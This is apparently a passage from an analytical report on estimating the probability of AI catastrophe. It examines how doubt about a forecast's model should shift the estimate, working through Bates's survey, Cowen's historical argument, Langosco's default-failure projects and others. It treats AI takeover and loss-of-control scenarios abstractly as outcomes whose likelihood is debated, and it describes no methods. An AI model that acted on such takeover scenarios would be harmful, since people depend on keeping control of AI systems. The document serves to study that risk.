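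Some philosophers and effective altruists (people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good) dispute that we can't compare projects by their long-term effects. Greaves and William MacAskill accept that probabilities may be imprecise, but doubt that any reasonable range is wide enough to make work on AI risk look nearly worthless. Others propose to decide by the effects we can weigh and set the rest aside, but which project this favours can depend on how we group the effects. A third proposal is to assume from the start that most actions make only a modest difference, so that fragile arguments for an enormous one should hardly change our minds. Its supporters admit that they assume this partly because it makes decisions possible, so the assumption doesn't show that the unforeseen effects are small.

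### From comparing actions to estimating a probability

These arguments are about which of two actions has better consequences, and they apply only partly to a single probability. A neglected consequence may be so good or so bad that it outweighs everything a donor had considered. The catch-all can't have that effect on an estimate of catastrophe, because r lies between 0 and 1 and u limits how much r counts. If q is 0.10 and u is 0.05, the overall credence stays between 0.095 and 0.145 whatever r is. Someone who thinks she has probably considered what matters can be quite ignorant about r and still have a fairly precise estimate.

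We may also know how an action affects the probability of catastrophe without knowing whether it does good overall. Suppose some research on controlling AI lowers the probability of a permanent AI takeover by two percentage points. It raises the probabilities of a lasting humane society and of a permanent tyranny run by people by one point each. Let a takeover be worth 0, a humane society 1, and a tyranny anything from −2 to 0. The research then changes the expected value of the future by somewhere between −0.01 and +0.01, so we can't say whether it helps overall, even though it makes AI catastrophe less likely.

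In another respect, the objection is stronger for a single probability. With two actions, we can argue that the unforeseen effects cancel because our evidence would look the same if we swapped the actions. Swapping catastrophe and safety in the same way supports an r of one half, not an r equal to q. Anyone who defends the symmetry baseline therefore needs a different argument, such as the claim that the possibilities people have considered are a fair sample of those they haven't.

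So the objection shows that ignorance alone doesn't establish r = q, but it doesn't support any particular r above or below q either, because choosing that value would also require a reason.

### What the AI debate has done with this

Some critics conclude that governments should not use these probabilities at all. In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with asteroids. Astronomers can model how often large impacts happen from thousands of small ones, but Narayanan and Kapoor know of no such model for AI. They also point out that a model that yields a risk estimate (q in this report's notation) cannot also supply the probability that it is wrong (u) or the risk if it is (r).

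Narayanan and Kapoor also don't think a forecaster's record can make up for a missing model. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around a hundred million forecasts, scored by a standard method, to be reasonably sure which forecaster is better. So a forecaster could overstate very small risks by a large factor without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, but that is a separate claim about forecasters and needs its own evidence.

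Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of risk estimates and that do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. A reader replies that uncertainty also means the risk could be high, and asks why policies shouldn't have to be helpful in that case too. The reader has a point, because a government that requires benefits at the bottom of the range without checking how its policies perform at the top favours low estimates, just as maxmin favours high ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, but unreliable probabilities can't support that claim either.

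*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026, Center for Security and Emerging Technology) proposes using more than one number. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star while two are blank. In Lohn's terms, your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three sides you haven't seen could have stars too. If asked for a probability, you might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

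All three answers follow from the formula for overall credence. The unseen sides give a u of 1/2, and the seen ones give a q of 1/3. Setting r to 0 gives the Belief of 1/6, and setting it to 1 gives the Plausibility of 4/6. The answer of 1/3 comes from the symmetry baseline, which assumes that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones.

Lohn suggests asking experts how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is, and treating the rest as ignorance. This could change how we understand their disagreements. In one study, a sceptical group put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn shows that both groups could have given the evidence for catastrophe the same weight, which Lohn calls Belief, of just 0.0005. Lohn calculates probability by leaving ignorance out and dividing the weight of the evidence for catastrophe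 by the total weight of the evidence on both sides. The sceptics would therefore get 0.001 if they gave the evidence against catastrophe a weight of 0.4995, and the concerned group would get 0.25 if they gave it a weight of 0.0015. Nobody asked the groups for these weights, so we don't know whether this is what they thought.

Those figures would put the concerned group's ignorance at 0.998 and the Plausibility of catastrophe at 0.9985. Lohn remarks that high ignorance may produce alarmingly large Plausibility numbers and so motivate more aggressive policy. But the Plausibility of *no* catastrophe would also be high, at 0.9995. When people know almost nothing, a claim and its denial both have high Plausibility, so a government that acts on only one of the two numbers introduces a bias of its own.

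The results also depend heavily on what experts mean by their answers. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the remainder is ignorance, Lohn's method gives a combined Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. If the remainder is confidence that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042 for both Belief and Plausibility, and another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn calls this variation in results an important shortcoming.

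In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, the AI researcher Ngo says he thinks many arguments about AI risk go wrong because the two sides follow different conventions for reporting probabilities. Some people report what their own model of the world implies, while others first adjust the figure for what the model may have missed. If someone in the first group announces a 90% chance of doom, a listener in the second hears a claim to have foreseen almost everything, and they end up arguing about whether anyone can predict the future. Ngo advises people to describe their model directly, for example by saying that they see very few plausible paths to survival.

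Ngo would estimate how much to allow for gaps in a model from the kind of evidence behind it, such as how long someone has studied the subject and how many successful predictions they have made. That may help with u, but it does not determine r. A commenter similarly says that doubt about a pessimistic model is reassuring only if the opinion one falls back on is reassuring.

Ngo thinks the best format for an explicit estimate would be "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty". In practice, people often count the Knightian part as "false" when they think the burden of proof is on those who say "true". Ngo admits to doing this too, but calls it unprincipled. With a q of 0.10 and a u of 0.3, the full estimate would be 7% catastrophe, 63% no catastrophe and 30% Knightian uncertainty. Someone who puts the burden of proof on those who predict catastrophe would report only 7% for catastrophe,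 while someone who puts it on those who predict safety would report 37%.

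## When does doubt about an estimate tell you which way to correct it?

When doubt about an estimate seems to show which way the estimate is wrong, the direction can come from a further premise about what the estimate leaves out. That premise can be so obvious that people don't notice they are using it. For example, if physicists calculate that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the Earth, the possibility that they made a mistake looks like a reason to worry more. Similarly, someone who adds up every danger she can think of will expect the true total to be higher, because she has probably missed some. Someone who multiplies several uncertain probabilities may instead hear that her answer is too high.

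### Mistakes behind a very low estimate

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss risk analyses that arrive at very small probabilities. An analyst can only calculate how likely a catastrophe is if her argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the soundness of the argument, the probability a reader wants is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not-A)P(not-A)

This is the formula for the overall credence again, with u as the probability that the argument is unsound and r as the probability of catastrophe if it is. In their example, a safety report puts a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only one chance in a thousand of containing a flaw. Even if it does, she thinks the catastrophe has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening:

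0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

Her overall credence is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the safety report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the analysts had calculated one in a trillion instead, her credence would hardly have changed.

A one-in-1,000 chance that the analysts made a mistake is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, where an arithmetic mistake can kill, staff get about 1–2% of doses wrong. Physicists who assessed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), an American particle accelerator, put the risk that it would produce a dangerous form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step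 had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk they calculated.

None of this evidence concerns r, however. Ord and colleagues argue that doubt should raise an extremely low estimate because practically any value of r will be higher. They concede that this doesn't hold for every estimate, since a flaw in the argument might mean that the catastrophe is even less likely than the analysts thought. Doubt lowers an extremely high estimate, as in Langosco's sketch, where 99% became 90%.

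The premise is that r is not below one in a billion. Almost anyone would grant this, because denying it would take a second argument for safety that is as strong as the first and still holds if the first fails. Physicists tried to provide such backup arguments for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Several theories imply that any black holes it made would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, the black holes would probably also be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger from charged black holes. If that argument fails too, the long lives of certain dense stars show that such black holes would not consume the Earth quickly. Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, which is a reason to think r is small.

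According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who helped write that LHC analysis, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 in a talk at Oxford. Suppose the argument for such a figure has a one-in-a-billion chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The probability of disaster is then about 10^-18, which is still small but 10^22 times as large as 10^-40.

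A safety argument can also contain a real flaw without the danger being any greater. The RHIC collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a mistake in the case for its safety. The argument treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to observe it. After correcting for this, they put the risk from accelerators at less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the earlier limit. Someone who had raised her estimate because she suspected a flaw would have been right about the flaw, but correcting it gave no reason for a higher estimate.

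A higher probability also doesn't always change what one should do. Critics asked whether this reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that a dropped pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it. Doubt raises both probabilities above zero by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change.

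### More room on one side

The same formula shows how far doubt could move any estimate. Because r is a probability, it lies between 0 and 1. Putting those two values into (1 − u)q + ur gives the limits on the overall credence:

lowest (r = 0): (1 − u)q

highest (r = 1): (1 − u)q + u

The distance between the limits is always u. The model estimate q lies somewhere between them, with uq of room below it and u(1 − q) above. With a u of 0.3:

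| Model estimate (q) | Lowest overall credence | Highest overall credence | Room below q | Room above q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

Raising an estimate of 0.10 because nine-tenths of the possible values of r lie above it treats every value of r as equally likely. This is the principle of indifference again, and it amounts to setting r at one half. If she has reason to think that r is 0.05, her overall credence is 0.085, even though most of the possible values are above 0.10.

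She needs a weaker premise as q gets closer to 0. To raise an estimate of one in a billion, she only has to believe that r is above one in a billion. But raising an estimate of 10% requires her to believe that catastrophe would follow more than one time in ten if the argument failed, a substantive claim about AI that many people would dispute. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was 10%, so the reasoning about extreme estimates doesn't show which way to correct it.

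You can tell which way to correct an estimate if it is very close to 0% or 100%. David Thorstad put the probability of AI catastrophe at one in five million. If there is a 5% chance that his reasoning is unsound, and the probability of catastrophe would be one in a thousand in that case, the possibility of error alone contributes one in 20,000, which is 250 times his figure. Someone who puts the probability at 99.99%, but allows a 5% chance that her argument fails and a 10% chance of safety if it does, should lower her estimate to about 99.5%. Both corrections assume that the original figures made no allowance for error. If they did, the allowance was very small, and one can ask what justified it.

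### Lists that contain only one kind of item

An incomplete list of routes to catastrophe can also seem to show that an estimate is too low. Suppose someone estimates the probability of AI catastrophe by adding up the probabilities of the routes she knows. She gives 4% to AI systems seizing control, 2% to people using AI to build a weapon that kills everyone, and 1% to a gradual loss of control, for a total of 7%. If she thinks of another route and gives it 1%, the total rises to 8%. As long as the old figures stay the same, adding a route can't lower the total.

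If she instead lists ways to survive, each one she adds lowers the estimate. In the model with four survival stories, adding a fifth with even odds halved the probability of doom, from 6.25% to 3.125%.

In both cases she has the same reason for humility, which is that her list is probably incomplete. If it contains only dangers, she has in effect counted everything else as safe, so correcting for what she left out raises her estimate. If it contains only protections, she has in effect counted everything else as deadly, so the correction lowers it.

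In his commentary on the four-story model, Dung therefore treats an estimate built from destruction stories as a lower bound on the probability of doom and one built from survival stories as an upper bound. He recommends making both estimates. For someone with a q of 0.10 and a u of 0.3, the bounds are 7% and 37%, the same as the limits in the table above. The gap between them is u, the probability of the catch-all.

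She can also check the two lists against each other. If her destruction stories add up to 12% but her survival stories leave at most 6% for destruction, at least one of the estimates is wrong. Dung expects the range to narrow as people examine more scenarios. But the bounds don't favour any particular figure within the range.

Dung describes a survival story that people can miss, in which there are many superhuman AI systems, some of them hostile to human goals and beyond human control. Humanity might survive because the others would stop any system that tried to take over, much as no single person has been able to destroy humanity so far. Cappelen and colleagues count this as a form of oversight. Dung replies that people who didn't think of this scenario when estimating how likely oversight is to work will overestimate the probability of doom, even if their definition of oversight covers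 it. He also thinks it doesn't help to add a story defined as "all the other ways to survive", since nobody can estimate the probability of a group of scenarios without some idea of what is in it.

These figures are bounds only if new ideas leave the old estimates unchanged, but a new way to monitor AI systems, as in the earlier example, could lower them. If it halved the probability of every danger on a list that adds up to 7%, the total would drop to 3.5%, below the supposed lower bound. The 6.25% upper bound could also be too low, because it assumes that a technical plateau makes humanity safe, which Vredenburgh doubts. If half of all futures contain a plateau and AI still causes a catastrophe in one in ten of those, the probability of doom rises by 5 points to 11.25%.

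Arguments about unknown existential risks in general often start from a list of dangers. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who devised the hidden-flaw formula, imagines asking the scientists of 1930 to list the existential risks of the next hundred years. They would have missed most of the risks he discusses, since nobody discovered nuclear fission until 1938, and genetic engineering and computers came later still. The newer risks also tend to get higher estimates. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million from an asteroid or comet, one in 1,000 from nuclear war and one in ten from unaligned AI. Someone who extends the trend may conclude that the worst dangers are ones nobody has thought of yet.

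Another explanation for the trend is that people may overestimate new risks because they know so little about them. Ord has said in an interview that an asteroid strike might look like a very plausible way to go extinct until one remembers that humanity has lasted 2,000 centuries without one, and that newer risks have no such reassuring track record. Some early fears about nuclear war concerned mechanisms that turned out not to be serious, although scientists later found a more plausible one in nuclear winter. A list of the dangers discovered since 1930 also omits safeguards discovered in the same period, such as new vaccines. The list supports a large u, but because it includes only dangers, we can't infer r from it.

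Even a number for unforeseen dangers may not show which way to correct an estimate. Ord gives unforeseen risks of human origin about a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century. If we apply a similar figure to AI, it corresponds to u × r, the probability that something unforeseen decides the outcome *and* that the result is a catastrophe. It could come from a u of 1/3 and an r of 1/10, or from a u of 1/15 and an r of 1/2. If q is 0.10, allowing for the unforeseen would leave the estimate at 0.10 in the first case and raise it to about 0.127 in the second.

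### Multiplying uncertain probabilities

Some people have argued that uncertainty about the steps towards catastrophe should make us less worried. Their method comes from work on the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, such as the share of habitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that it is a mistake to use a single best guess for each factor.

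In their simplified example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that intelligent life arises around a star, and each could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. A best guess of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, we would expect 100 civilisations, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 × 10^-44. But if we let each factor vary over its whole range, the product is often tiny and about 21% of simulated galaxies are empty, so finding no civilisations would not be very surprising.

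The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both calculations, but the chance of there being none differs, because a few very crowded possible galaxies keep the average up while many others are nearly empty. To get the chance that we are alone, Sandberg and colleagues calculate the chance of an empty galaxy for each possible expected number of civilisations, then take an ordinary average of those chances, weighted by how probable each number is.

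In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applies the idea to the risk that out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Bates asked 42 people, mostly readers of forums where AI risk is a common topic, for the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's report. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI going on to disempower nearly everyone, to 97%, for strong incentives to build and use AGI. Multiplying the six averages gives a risk of 18.7%.

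Bates then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six, and did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%. One low answer makes the product low however high the others are, because multiplying by a probability can't increase it. To summarise the 5,000 results, Bates used the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies all the odds together and takes the 5,000th root, and got the headline figure of 1.6%.

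The 1.6% figure can't be an overall credence if, as Bates suggests, the products describe worlds we might live in. The simulations give a 7.6% chance of a world where the risk is above 35%. As one reader pointed out, those worlds alone contribute more than 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%. The plain average of the simulated results is 9.7%.

Rheingans-Yoo objected to geometric averaging with an example in which a fair coin decides whether you flip a coin with a 99% chance of heads or one with a 1% chance. The probability of heads is 50%, but the geometric mean of 99% and 1% is about 10%. The geometric mean for tails is also about 10%, so the two don't add up to 100%. The objection doesn't quite apply to Bates, who averaged odds. The geometric mean of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 is 1 to 1, or 50%.

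That reply does not apply to a later example from the same discussion. Suppose you win if a fair coin and a second coin both land heads, and the second coin is equally likely to have a 2% or a 98% chance of heads. Your chance of winning is then either 1% or 49%, so your overall credence should be the average, 25%. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If someone offers you a bet that pays $80 if you win and loses you $20 otherwise, you gain $5 on average by accepting, but you would turn it down if you used the 9% estimate.

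### Do the steps rise and fall together?

Even with the right kind of average, the answer depends on how the steps are related. Suppose catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, for an average of 0.5.

| How the steps are related | Possible probabilities of catastrophe | Overall credence |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01, 0.09, 0.09, 0.81 | 0.25 |
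| Both high or both low | 0.01, 0.81 | 0.41 |
| One high when the other is low | 0.09 | 0.09 |

If the steps are independent, the median world has a risk of only 0.09 and three worlds in four are at or below that, so we probably live in a fairly safe world. The credence is still 0.25, the same as 0.5 × 0.5, so our uncertainty about each step has not changed it. Uncertainty raises the credence if the probabilities of the steps tend to be high or low together, and lowers it if one tends to be high when the other is low.

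For AI there is some reason to expect the steps to move together. If it is hard to give AI the right goals, it may also be hard to notice and stop a system with the wrong ones. By drawing each answer from a random person, Bates broke any such connection. The effect shows when we compare the shuffled answers with products that use each respondent's own six answers, which Bates calculated later in reply to readers:

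| Estimates from Bates's survey | Plain average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers, multiplied | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Shuffled answers, multiplied | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Some answers were missing, so the comparison isn't exact, but shuffling seems to account for a large part of the drop. Bates found some correlations between the steps, mostly involving the difficulty of alignment, and judged them too weak to change the main conclusion. They may be too weak to change the claim that most possible worlds are fairly safe, but they do change the average, which shuffling cuts almost in half.

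Readers resumed the dispute in the comments on Schukraft's (2023) *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline figure should have been the plain average of 9.7%. Ted Sanders explained that the comparison with aliens fails because an expected number of civilisations is a different quantity from the probability of having none, whereas averaging probabilities of catastrophe gives a probability of catastrophe. Jaime Sevilla defended the geometric mean of odds, which he said has the best record for combining forecasts of complex events. He noted that if one person in ten is certain of doom, the plain average must be at least 10%. He thought the real mistake was to assume independence, and would have calculated each person's total probability before combining them.

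On Bates's data, Sevilla's method gives 2.3% if we multiply each person's answers about the steps to get their overall probability. The survey also asked the same people for the overall probability directly, and the same averaging rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives 23.2% for those answers, about ten times as high. Some respondents evidently gave answers about the steps that don't fit their answer about the whole, and no averaging rule can show which they should revise.

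Sevilla's rule combines the opinions of different people, and its record with forecasts may justify using it for that. It doesn't follow that one person should use it to average over her own uncertainty. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is 1% and a 50% chance that it is 49%, the rules of probability require her credence to be 25%.

The spread of possible risks can still affect what someone should do. Bates compares the situation to buying a house with a 10% chance of an electrical fire each year. A builder then tells the owner that the yearly chance is 50% for houses wired by a man called Smith and 1% for all the others. If she thinks there is about an 18% chance that Smith wired hers, her estimate of the chance of a fire next year is still about 10%. But she now has an excellent reason to find out who did the wiring, because she should replace it if Smith did it and can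 stop worrying if he didn't.

### Correcting the same estimate twice

Each of these corrections adjusts a number that was not yet an overall credence, because it left out possible mistakes, unlisted possibilities or the most dangerous worlds. Once someone has made the correction, the same doubt is no reason to make it again. The reader of the safety report raised her estimate from one in a billion to one in a million. If she put the new figure through the formula again, with the same u and r, she would get about two in a million. If she kept going, her estimate would approach r, or one in a thousand, even though she had learned nothing new.

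Further doubt may even lower the estimate. Doubt about the safety report had raised it a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million. Ord and colleagues admit that their argument for this correction might itself be mistaken, and suppose, very pessimistically, that there is a 90% chance that readers should take safety reports at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million, which is a tenth of the corrected figure.

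Anyone correcting an estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe therefore needs to know whether it already includes the doubt. Suppose two people both say 10%, and both have a u of 0.3 and an r of 0.2. The first is reporting only what her model implies, as Ngo thinks many people do, so her overall credence should be 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 13%. The second started with a model estimate of about 5.7% and reached 10% by making this same adjustment. Raising her estimate to 13% would count the same doubt twice.

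## What reasons do the two sides give for thinking that surprises favour safety or danger?

Someone who says that the unknown makes AI safer is claiming that r, the catastrophe rate of the unforeseen, is lower than the model estimate q, while someone who says it makes AI more dangerous is claiming that r is higher. A reason for either claim has to be about possibilities that nobody has listed, and it can't already be part of the case for q. Suppose a forecaster reached 10% partly because she thinks AI will be hard to control. She can't count that difficulty again to raise her estimate for whatever she has missed, unless she thinks control would be even harder in those cases.

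### Fire, printing and "boom!"

In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, first published on his blog in 2023, Cowen bases his agnosticism about AI on history. When printing began, no one had any real idea what changes it would bring, and he thinks the same is true of fire and fossil fuels. The printing press helped bring about the scientific and industrial revolutions, but also the Wars of Religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have the press.

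This record is good evidence for a large u but weaker evidence about r. The cases are relevant, since by Cowen's account unforeseen effects decided what these technologies did, and none of them ended humanity. But there are only three. Laplace's rule of succession gives the next case a (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) chance of catastrophe, or 20%, which would raise an estimate of 10%. Cowen also judges fire and printing by whether they did more good than harm. A new technology could be very likely to pass that test and still have a 5% chance of killing everyone.

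Cowen's better argument is that people find good outcomes harder to imagine than bad ones. He writes that "it is easier to destroy than create", so people who think about the future from a blank slate become more pessimistic the longer they talk. They can describe destruction in one word ("boom!") but find it hard to explain how a changed society would work. Cowen wants our "inner Hayekian" to resist this pessimism. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that markets use knowledge that no single person has. If good outcomes come from millions of small, unplanned adjustments, nobody can describe them beforehand, and a list of foreseen outcomes will contain too few of them.

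That would be a positive reason for asymmetry. Suppose AI could turn out in a hundred equally likely ways, of which 20 are catastrophic and 80 are safe. Because harms are easier to imagine, people think of 16 of the catastrophic ways but only 24 of the safe ones. Their list has 40 entries, so q is 16/40, or 0.40. Of the 60 ways they have missed, only 4 are catastrophic, so r is 4/60, or about 0.067. With a u of 0.6, their overall credence should be:

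0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.067 ≈ 0.20

Their model estimate was twice that, and admitting that the list is incomplete corrects it.

The argument fails if a forecaster has already allowed for people muddling through in ways she can't describe. That broad possibility covers most of the good outcomes missing from her list, so her q includes them. Cowen may also mean that a disaster seems more believable once someone has described it. If so, her estimates for the disasters on her list are too high, and she should lower them whether or not she has missed anything.

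A harder problem is that a pessimist could use Cowen's premise to argue for a high r. If destruction is easier than creation, it should be easier in the world as well as in conversation, so unplanned developments should do harm more often than good. Cowen's argument works only if harms are even easier to describe than to cause. He may be right about that, but he offers no evidence for it.

### Did Cowen commit a fallacy?

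Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, accuses Cowen of arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He says he has trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's case, and tries three: the low base rate, the number of possible scenarios, and a rule that anything unproven has a probability of zero. Alexander compares that rule to the reasoning of doctors who told the public to relax because they had found no studies showing that the new coronavirus could spread between people, even though nobody had shown that it couldn't.

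Alexander is right that uncertainty alone doesn't make AI safe, but he doesn't answer Cowen's most direct reason for expecting the surprises to be better than the listed outcomes. He quotes the "boom!" passage, which gives that reason, but doesn't use it in any of his three versions of Cowen's argument.

*AI risks* (2023), a blog post written three days after Cowen's essay, links to a long rebuttal by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and to Cowen's reply to Alexander. Alexander says in *Open Thread 270* that he answered this reply, and that some of the discussion was about whether he had misunderstood Cowen. That May, Cowen summarised his position in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), saying that people who think AI will destroy mankind need to make a more convincing case. Even if that demand is fair, their failure to meet it wouldn't show that r is low.

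Cowen also writes that all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely. Almost any detailed story about the future is unlikely, but catastrophe covers many such stories and can be probable even if each one is unlikely. *Simple argument that AI poses danger* makes a case for worry without naming a scenario. It argues that AI will probably change life on Earth more in a short time than anything has since our species began, and that people find rapid change hard to steer when powerful countries and companies want different things, so the result could be terrible for humanity. The conclusion is only that a catastrophe is possible, so it supports an r of 1% and an r of 90% equally well.

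In *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*, Langosco gives an example of a correct prediction about a category of outcomes. In February 2020, some people put the probability that Covid would be a disaster at about 90%. They were right about the disaster, though usually wrong about the details. An optimist may likewise be right that people will find a way to cope with AI, even if she is wrong about how.

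### Who goes looking for arguments?

Cowen makes fun of nine-part arguments for doom that rest on concepts from an eleven-year-old forum discussion. The joke reflects a real worry about how arguments reach people. Those who find AI risk convincing may spend years developing the case for it, while those who don't usually move on without writing down their objections. A newcomer then meets many careful arguments for danger and few careful replies, even if good replies exist. If people have searched harder for dangers than for safeguards, more of what they have missed should be reassuring, so r should be below q.

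Selection can also favour optimism, because people who expect a project to fail seldom start it. The people who build AI are therefore probably more confident than the average observer. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, describes young scientists and engineers who take on a hard problem, ignore warnings from older colleagues and then find out that it is hard. When nobody has tried the problem, there are no older colleagues to warn them. His example is the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop on AI, whose organisers expected that a carefully chosen group could make a significant advance on problems such as machine language use or self-improvement in one summer.

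Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who expects to become a cynical veteran should become one now, since the first major AI failure may leave nobody alive to learn from it. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, and it is sound advice for someone who expects her estimate to rise on average. But the Dartmouth example shows only that AI research was harder than people expected. It took far longer than a summer, and the delay caused no deaths. The pattern supports a high r only if unexpected difficulties lead to catastrophe rather than to systems that don't work.

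The direction of the correction for selection therefore depends on where a forecaster got her list. A list from forums where people discuss AI risk may contain too few ways for things to go well, while a list from people who sell AI systems may contain too few dangers.

### Projects that fail by default

Langosco distinguishes default-success projects from default-failure projects. In a default-success project, such as running an airline, accidents are rare and usually need several independent failures at once, such as bad weather, a breakdown in communication and a pilot who doesn't follow the checklist. In a default-failure project, accidents are normal. A new program, for example, often has several bugs that would each crash it, so fixing the first one isn't enough. Langosco also counts a project as default-failure if people are trying it for the first time or if a competent opponent is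 trying to break the system. He thinks both are true of AGI.

Langosco uses the distinction to explain a dispute between two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the probability of doom high because nobody knows how to control an AGI or persuade people not to build one, and because every plausible scenario she has heard of ends in a takeover. Bob calls her overconfident because humans are bad at predicting new technologies. Langosco thinks they actually disagree about whether AGI is more like an airline or a new program. He argues that if Bob wants a lower number, he should give a concrete reason, such as the possibility that countries could agree not to build AGI for 40 years and use the time to make it safe.

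Langosco also doubts that a 90% estimate is much bolder than a 10% one, because the base rate of extinction from a new technology is close to zero. He considers 0.1% a reasonable first reaction to the idea. Going from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the odds of catastrophe by 111, while going from 10% to 90% multiplies them by 81. By this measure, Alice needs slightly stronger evidence to get from 0.1% to 10% than from 10% to 90%, which supports his point.

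But the distinction between the two kinds of project shows how high r is, not whether it is above q. Suppose a plane crashes only if three independent things go wrong on the same flight, each with a chance of one in 100. The chance of a crash is one in a million. If an unforeseen fault is certain to occur in place of one of the three, the chance rises to one in 10,000. Now suppose a program crashes if it has any of ten possible bugs, each with an independent one-in-four chance of being present. It has about a 94% chance of crashing, and an unforeseen bug can only raise that to 100%. The surprise increases the risk a hundredfold for the plane and by at most about six percentage points for the program. Both of these surprises are faults, and a helpful surprise would make more difference to the program, because its risk has much further to fall.

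### From 99% to 90%

This helps to explain why Langosco's sketch of a pessimist's reasoning ends with a lower number. Langosco writes that if AGI is mostly a default-failure project, uncertainty is a reason for pessimism. Yet in his sketch, doubt about the model lowers the estimate from 99% to 90%. How bad the pessimist thinks surprises are depends on how likely he thinks it is that his model is wrong. If u is 0.5, then:

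0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × r = 0.90, so r = 0.81

An r of 0.81 is grim, but it is below q. Other values of u give very different answers.

| Probability that the model fails (u) | Catastrophe rate if it does (r) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |

Someone who says only that doubt lowered his estimate from 99% to 90% could therefore think either that surprises are nearly always deadly or that they are mostly harmless. Langosco's pessimist says his model is almost certainly wrong, which puts him near the bottom of the table.

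The drop comes from good surprises that Langosco can partly describe: faster progress on safety, better methods for seeing what happens inside AI systems, more concern among AI researchers and more government action. These could reinforce one another. Regulation might delay AGI by about ten years, and in that time researchers might produce convincing demonstrations of the danger. Langosco thinks each of these scenarios is unlikely, but there are many of them. Strictly speaking, any possibility he can name belongs in q, so part of the drop is a correction to the 99%. He would still have to estimate r for the possibilities he can't name.

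He also thinks the effect of uncertainty depends on what is uncertain. Not knowing what the first AI to surpass human scientists will be like makes him more pessimistic, because a safety method that relies on particular assumptions about it will probably fail. But he is also unsure whether governments will restrict the training of large models, and this leaves him more optimistic than if he were certain they'd do nothing.

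People who expect technical surprises to be bad use an argument familiar in engineering. People design a safety method for the system they expect, so if the system turns out to be different, the method is more likely to work worse than better. A rocket, for example, flies only if many parts stay within narrow limits, and a mistake about those limits will rarely make it fly better than planned.

This is a real reason to think surprises favour danger, but it applies best to people with low estimates. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 2% because she trusts current safety methods. A surprise about how AI systems work could make those methods fail, so her r should be above 2%. A pessimist at 99% doesn't expect any method to work, so the same surprise would give him almost no reason to raise his estimate.

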